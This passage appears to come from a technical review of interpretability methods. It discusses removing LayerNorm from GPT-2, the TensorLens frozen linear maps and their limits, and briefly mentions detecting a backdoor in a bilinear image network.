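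Removing LayerNorm made one common method, direct logit attribution, exact. This method estimates how much a head adds to a token's logit by holding the final normalisation fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, its estimates were wrong by 49% of the true effect on average, and without LayerNorm the error was zero. Baroni and colleagues expected a similar gain for attribution patching, which uses gradients to predict the effect of replacing an activation. Its accuracy didn't improve at all, so the other nonlinearities must cause most of its errors.

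The new models also work somewhat differently from the originals. A few hidden units in GPT-2 Medium's last MLP regulate how confident its predictions are through the final LayerNorm. Ablating them raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm, which was more confident overall. The unusually large vectors at the first token disappeared, while the share of heads with an attention sink fell only from 55% to 45%. A circuit found in a model without LayerNorm therefore still has to be tested in the original.

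Riggs doubts that the method extends to gated models, because their layers have no Lipschitz constant. A toy calculation, in which the stream is a single number, shows why this matters more without normalisation. If each layer adds 10% of the stream, as a layer with a Lipschitz constant might, then after 16 layers a starting value of 0.5 grows to 2.3 and a starting value of 1 grows to 4.6. If each layer instead adds 10% of the stream's square, 0.5 grows to 1.9, but 1 grows to 26 million. Bilinear attention is even more sensitive, because doubling all its inputs multiplies its output by 32. Normalisation prevents this growth by resetting the size of each layer's input.

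Real layers can add to the stream or subtract from it, and training can keep it small, so the calculation doesn't prove that removal would fail. Baroni and colleagues used an extra loss term that targets the same problem. They needed it even for the larger GPT-2 models, whose MLPs do have a Lipschitz constant, and some runs still failed when gradients exploded. Running the procedure on both TinyLlama and the version Pearce and colleagues converted to bilinear layers would show whether gating makes removal harder and whether Swish makes any difference.

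### A linear description for one input

A standard model can be described exactly as a whole without retraining, but each description holds for only one input. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on a text and freezes every part that depends on that text. It keeps the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they took, and replaces each activation function φ(z) with multiplication by the fixed number φ(z)/z, which for ReLU is 1 or 0. The remaining operations are all linear, so the layers multiply into a single linear map from the input vectors to the output vectors. Applied to the same text, this map reproduces the model's output exactly, apart from bias terms, which the paper tracks separately.

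The map has an entry for every pair of input and output coordinates, or 17 billion entries for a 128-token text in a model with 1,024 dimensions. Atad and colleagues therefore condense it to one number for each pair of tokens, much like an attention pattern for the whole model. To test these numbers, they masked the tokens ranked highest in the map and measured how much the model's final representation changed. In BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, masking these tokens had a clearly larger effect than masking those chosen by older methods. The results were less conclusive for models that predict the next token, as large language models do. Memory limited the experiments to models of about a billion parameters.

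A frozen map gives little information about how the model behaves on nearby inputs. For example, if a layer computes x², TensorLens would write it at x = 3 as 3 times x. At x = 4, this frozen map gives 12 instead of 16, while the tangent line at 3 would give 15. Atad and colleagues prove a bound on this error, but the bound only adds up how much the map's output and the model's output can each change, so it doesn't show that the two change together.

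The map also hides interactions. For the AND gate x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), one can freeze the first factor and attribute the whole output to x₂, or freeze the second and attribute it all to x₁. Both attributions are exact at that input, but neither shows that the output requires both factors. The same choice arises in SwiGLU layers, where one can freeze either the gate or the linear branch. A bilinear layer's interaction matrix does show the interaction, because it contains a coefficient for each pair of inputs.

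Atad and colleagues make the maps somewhat more general by averaging them over several examples of one relation, such as which workplace goes with which profession. On most relations in Pythia 1B, an average over three examples predicted the model's answers for new cases better than an earlier linear method did. On some, such as the typical age for an occupation, both methods did little better than guessing.

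Freezing the attention weights also leaves unexplained why a head attends where it does, a question Jermyn and colleagues could not answer. Each map describes one run, so it can't reveal a mechanism that the run didn't use. For example, if the backdoored network were run on a house number without the diamond trigger, the map would have no separate entry for the diamond's effect in combination with other pixels. Tensor similarity could detect that backdoor without the trigger, but only because the network was bilinear.
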